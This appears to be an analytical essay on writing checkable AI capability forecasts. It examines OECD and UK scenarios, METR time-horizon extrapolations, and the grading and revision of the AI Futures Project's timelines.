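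The limit is less clear than it looks, because 43,830 minutes is a calendar month, counting nights and weekends. A person working 40 hours a week would need 18 weeks, or more than four working months, to work that long. The other entries also use calendar time, so the "2 days" in Progress Slows are 48 hours of work, or six working days, and the "24 days" in Progress Continues are more than three working months. A minister who read them as working days would imagine much weaker systems than the extrapolation describes. On the constant trend, AI would reach a working month of about 170 hours in early 2029, over a year before the scenario's date.

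Two other details affect anyone trying to reproduce the figures. First, the paper's text gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, but its table of inputs gives 137. The 217 is probably a typo for "2:17", since 137 minutes is 2 hours 17 minutes. Starting from 217 would put every later value about four and a half months ahead. Second, the paper doesn't state its start date. Its figure of 24 days is eight doublings from 137 minutes, or 56 months, so Hobbs and colleagues apparently counted from about October 2025, when they stopped collecting evidence.

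### Other kinds of task

Hobbs and colleagues applied the same rules to six other kinds of task, using METR's estimates. The last three columns give their figures for mid-2030.

| Kind of task | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 1 day | Over 1 month | 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month |
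| Software | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over 1 month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |

The entry for scientific questions in Progress Continues must be a slip, since it is lower than the one in Progress Slows.

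The table shows that time horizons within a single scenario differ widely by skill. In Progress Slows, they range from an hour to over a month. AI's horizon for driving starts out about 50 times as long as its horizon for using a computer, but in the extrapolation for Progress Continues, the horizon for using a computer is at least 30 times as long as the one for driving by 2030. It would be unwise to plan on this reversal, because it depends entirely on doubling times for which, as Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge, there are fewer data than for software.

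### The UK's described trajectories

The Government Office for Science defined its levels mainly in words. Its June 2026 scenarios have three capability trajectories for 2030:

1. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks.
2. AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain domains.
3. AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The office used METR's time horizons as one source among many and says that the trajectories aren't a simple extrapolation from any benchmark. This makes them less vulnerable to a mistake in one trend but harder to check, because nobody has listed the cognitive tasks that AI must do "most" of.

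The office also scores capability from 1 to 5, but its scale covers the range of outcomes it considers plausible for 2030, and even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. An OECD score of 3 for vision should refer to the same ability in any year, but if the UK updates its scenarios in 2028, a 1 could describe a far more capable system than it does now. A reader comparing the two editions might then mistakenly conclude that the slowest scenario hadn't changed.

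Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and their descriptions of AI are nearly identical. Progress slows after 2028 in both, in Slow Burn because of limits to computing power, data and existing methods, and in Open Frontier because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Keeping the capability level separate from its cause is good practice, because an observer in 2030 can then check the level without first working out why progress slowed.

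In both scenarios, AI works about as well as a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks and can deal with people and services on a user's behalf. This level of capability is very close to the OECD's Progress Slows scenario, so the UK's set has no scenario similar to Progress Stalls.

### Checking the stalled scenario

Leaving out the plateau looks reasonable in hindsight. The Progress Stalls scenario had a software horizon of about four hours in 2030, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the OECD's paper, was already about 12 hours. But METR had changed its tasks in January, so some of that difference comes from the new tasks.

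METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes on the original tasks and 214 on the revised ones. The published horizons rose from 137 minutes in August to 12 hours in February, which is 2.4 doublings. Re-estimating the same model accounts for 0.6 of these, and better models account for the other 1.8, or about three quarters of the change. Better models therefore doubled the horizon every three and a half months, whereas the published figures alone would suggest a doubling every two and a half.

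A fair test of the scenario also requires converting its plateau of 274 minutes to the revised tasks, and the conversion rate varies by model. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the revised tasks and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which would put the plateau at about seven hours or about five. Opus 4.5's rate is probably the better one to use because its horizon was close to 274 minutes. Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours is well above both figures, but its 95% interval started at 5.3 hours, so in February there was still some doubt that it had passed the plateau.

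No conversion is necessary on the original tasks. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes, slightly above the plateau. AI had therefore probably passed the OECD's stalled level for 2030 three months before the OECD published it. By November 2026, METR's estimate for the best models was about a working week, which left no reasonable doubt that AI had passed that level.

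This rules out a plateau in software at the 2025 level, but not one at the 2027 level or a plateau in robotics. A planner who wants to keep the scenario should move its starting point to the systems of late 2026.

### Checking the other three

The same data can test the scenarios in which progress continues. The table applies their rules up to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was available, starting first from GPT-5's original horizon and then from the revised one.

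| Scenario | Starting from 137 minutes | Starting from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 7.4 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Continues | 8.3 hours | 12.9 hours |
| Accelerates | 8.8 hours | 13.8 hours |
| METR's estimate for the best models | About 40 hours | About 40 hours |

AI outpaced even the Progress Accelerates scenario by a factor of about three. A constant doubling time of about three and a half months would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that progress is accelerating in the way that scenario describes. The main problem was the starting pace of seven months, which was the average doubling time since 2019. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time had been only five and a half months for models released since 2023. "Progress continues" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which period's pace is meant.

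The three rules also differ by only 20% after 13 months, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Even after three years, they give 27, 81 and 264 hours from the original start, each only about three times the one before. Annual checks of the time horizon would therefore reveal little about which rule AI was following until late in the decade, though they can show quite early that all the curves start too low.

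The levels for 2030 are further apart, but perhaps still not far enough. The horizon grows about 12-fold from Progress Stalls to Progress Slows, and again from Progress Slows to Progress Continues. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, also spans a factor of about 12. A measurement that uncertain could easily fit two neighbouring scenarios.

If the OECD's rules were restarted from 40 hours in September 2026, AI would reach the scale's one-month limit in early 2029 at a constant doubling time of seven months. At METR's most recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would do so around the end of 2027. Progress Slows is the only scenario in which the horizon would still be just below the limit in mid-2030. Anyone who sets levels for 2030 now will need some other measure for the faster scenarios, such as success on commissioned projects or the amount of help a system needs.

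### A forecast for the end of 2026

A wrong forecast can be more informative than a wrong scenario because a forecast comes with probabilities. In January, when METR's best measured software horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend would have taken it to just under 20 hours, and she went slightly higher in case the faster recent trend continued. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

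By early March, she thought this forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's November estimate was about 40 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, 40 hours in September would become 70 to 85 hours by the end of December. Her first forecast therefore looks too low and her second somewhat too high, though both are hard to score because METR changed its tasks.

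Her published reasoning shows where the January forecast went wrong. The starting point was fine, but she gave too little weight to the recent pace of progress. She corrected this mistake, which the OECD's curves also contain, within two months.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has made more of its predictions checkable than most groups have. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

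The individual results varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points, which was only about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which prediction is used for comparison. The graph published with the scenario contained an error. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the underlying model. Readers in 2025 had only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast. The 1.04 figure is more useful for deciding whether to keep the model.

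The overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

Kokotajlo uses these grades to adjust his forecasts. He writes a detailed trajectory, later checks whether events are roughly following it, and then stretches or compresses the rest of the timetable. An event 20 months into the scenario would take about 27 months at 75% of the pace and 33 months at 60%. This is a simple way to keep using an old scenario, but it assumes that the remaining events will come in the right order and at a steady pace.

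### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

The group has also revised its forecasts several times. The table shows the median dates for the automated coder milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
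| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures gave several reasons for the April change. New models had done well, METR had revised its tasks, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this would account for about six of the 18 months by which his date moved. A reader who saw only the two dates could mistakenly attribute all 18 months to progress in AI.

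*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a current uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives September 2027. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it gives spring 2030.

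*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also specifies that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had never fully settled whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Under the new assumption, if a government restricts AI in 2027 and the automated coder does not appear, that will not count against their forecast. This is a legitimate choice, and a forecast that leaves the question open is very hard to score.

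The ranges matter as much as the medians because they affect how easily a forecast can be shown to be wrong. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Events could show by 2031 that Kokotajlo was badly wrong, but almost any outcome would be consistent with Lifland's forecast.

A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and Lifland's median implies 50%. If it arrives by then, Halstead scores 0.16 and Lifland 0.25. If it doesn't, Halstead scores 0.36 and Lifland 0.25. Readers could judge who is the better forecaster from dozens of such results, but not reliably from one.

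### The November revision

The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

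Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the estimate had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took 80% of the extra 0.9, which is about 0.7, and so estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under the group's most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

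The group deserves credit for reporting this failure so quickly. The new forecast is less secure than the number of supporting methods suggests. Most of its simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure. But several of these methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of them, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR's 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the speed-up due to AI would be only 8%, and that relies on METR's 80% figure for AI's share, which is explicitly a guess.

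The revision also changes the assessment of *AI 2027*. In August, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, it calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of schedule. Both can be true because the August figure averages many measures, while the November figure covers only the speed-up. An average can therefore hide progress on the measure that matters most.

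### Writing a level that someone can check

Most of the trouble in these examples came from details that the writers could have fixed on the first day. A level such as "AI can do month-long software tasks by 2030" becomes checkable once its author has settled the following:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The best system on public sale, excluding companies' internal models |
| Date | 30 June 2030 |
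| Work | Software projects with written instructions and no outside help |
| Length | 170 hours of work for a professional new to the project |
| Success | At least 50% of projects, with cheating counted as failure |
| Test | METR's November 2026 tasks, or a successor linked to them |
| Uncertain results | Reached if the whole 95% interval is above 170 hours, missed if it is all below, otherwise undecided |
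| If the test no longer exists | Five experienced managers judge 20 commissioned projects |

Giving the length in hours avoids confusion between calendar and working months. The rule for uncertain results matters because METR's intervals are wide, and without it a writer will be tempted to choose the convenient end later. The fallback is crude, since ten successes in 20 projects would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. It would still distinguish a system that nearly always succeeds from one that hardly ever does.

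Readers can check an OECD indicator score for 2030 only if the OECD, or someone using the same method, rates the systems of that year. In case nobody does, a scenario writer could attach two or three test tasks to each score. For a manipulation score, one task could be setting a table in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Forecasters should also set levels for a checkpoint well before the final year. Someone who had written down the OECD's curves as horizons for September 2026 would have known by November that they all started too low.

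### Revising without losing the record

A revised level should appear beside the old one, with the reason for the change. Common reasons are that AI has progressed faster or slower than expected, the test has changed, or the author has changed their mind about what the level requires. The AI Futures Project's April update involved all three. Recalculating the date after each change in turn would have shown how much each one moved it.

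When a test changes, its owner should run several models on both versions, as METR did in January. At least one model should be close to the level being converted, since the conversion differed greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The author can then convert the old level and keep the original figure for grading.

Forecasts and scenarios need different rules for revision. A forecaster should respond to every piece of good evidence, so the AI Futures Project was right to change its dates within a week of METR's report. A government that rewrote its scenarios each time new evidence appeared would never finish testing a policy against them. It should rewrite them when they no longer cover the futures that well-informed people take seriously.

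By that standard, both official sets already need attention. AI has passed the software level in the OECD's slowest scenario. In the UK's fastest trajectory, AI doesn't outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until 2029, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that it will happen before 2028. Their forecast may well be wrong, but a department that doubts it can still spend an afternoon considering what it would do if AI reached that level before 2028.
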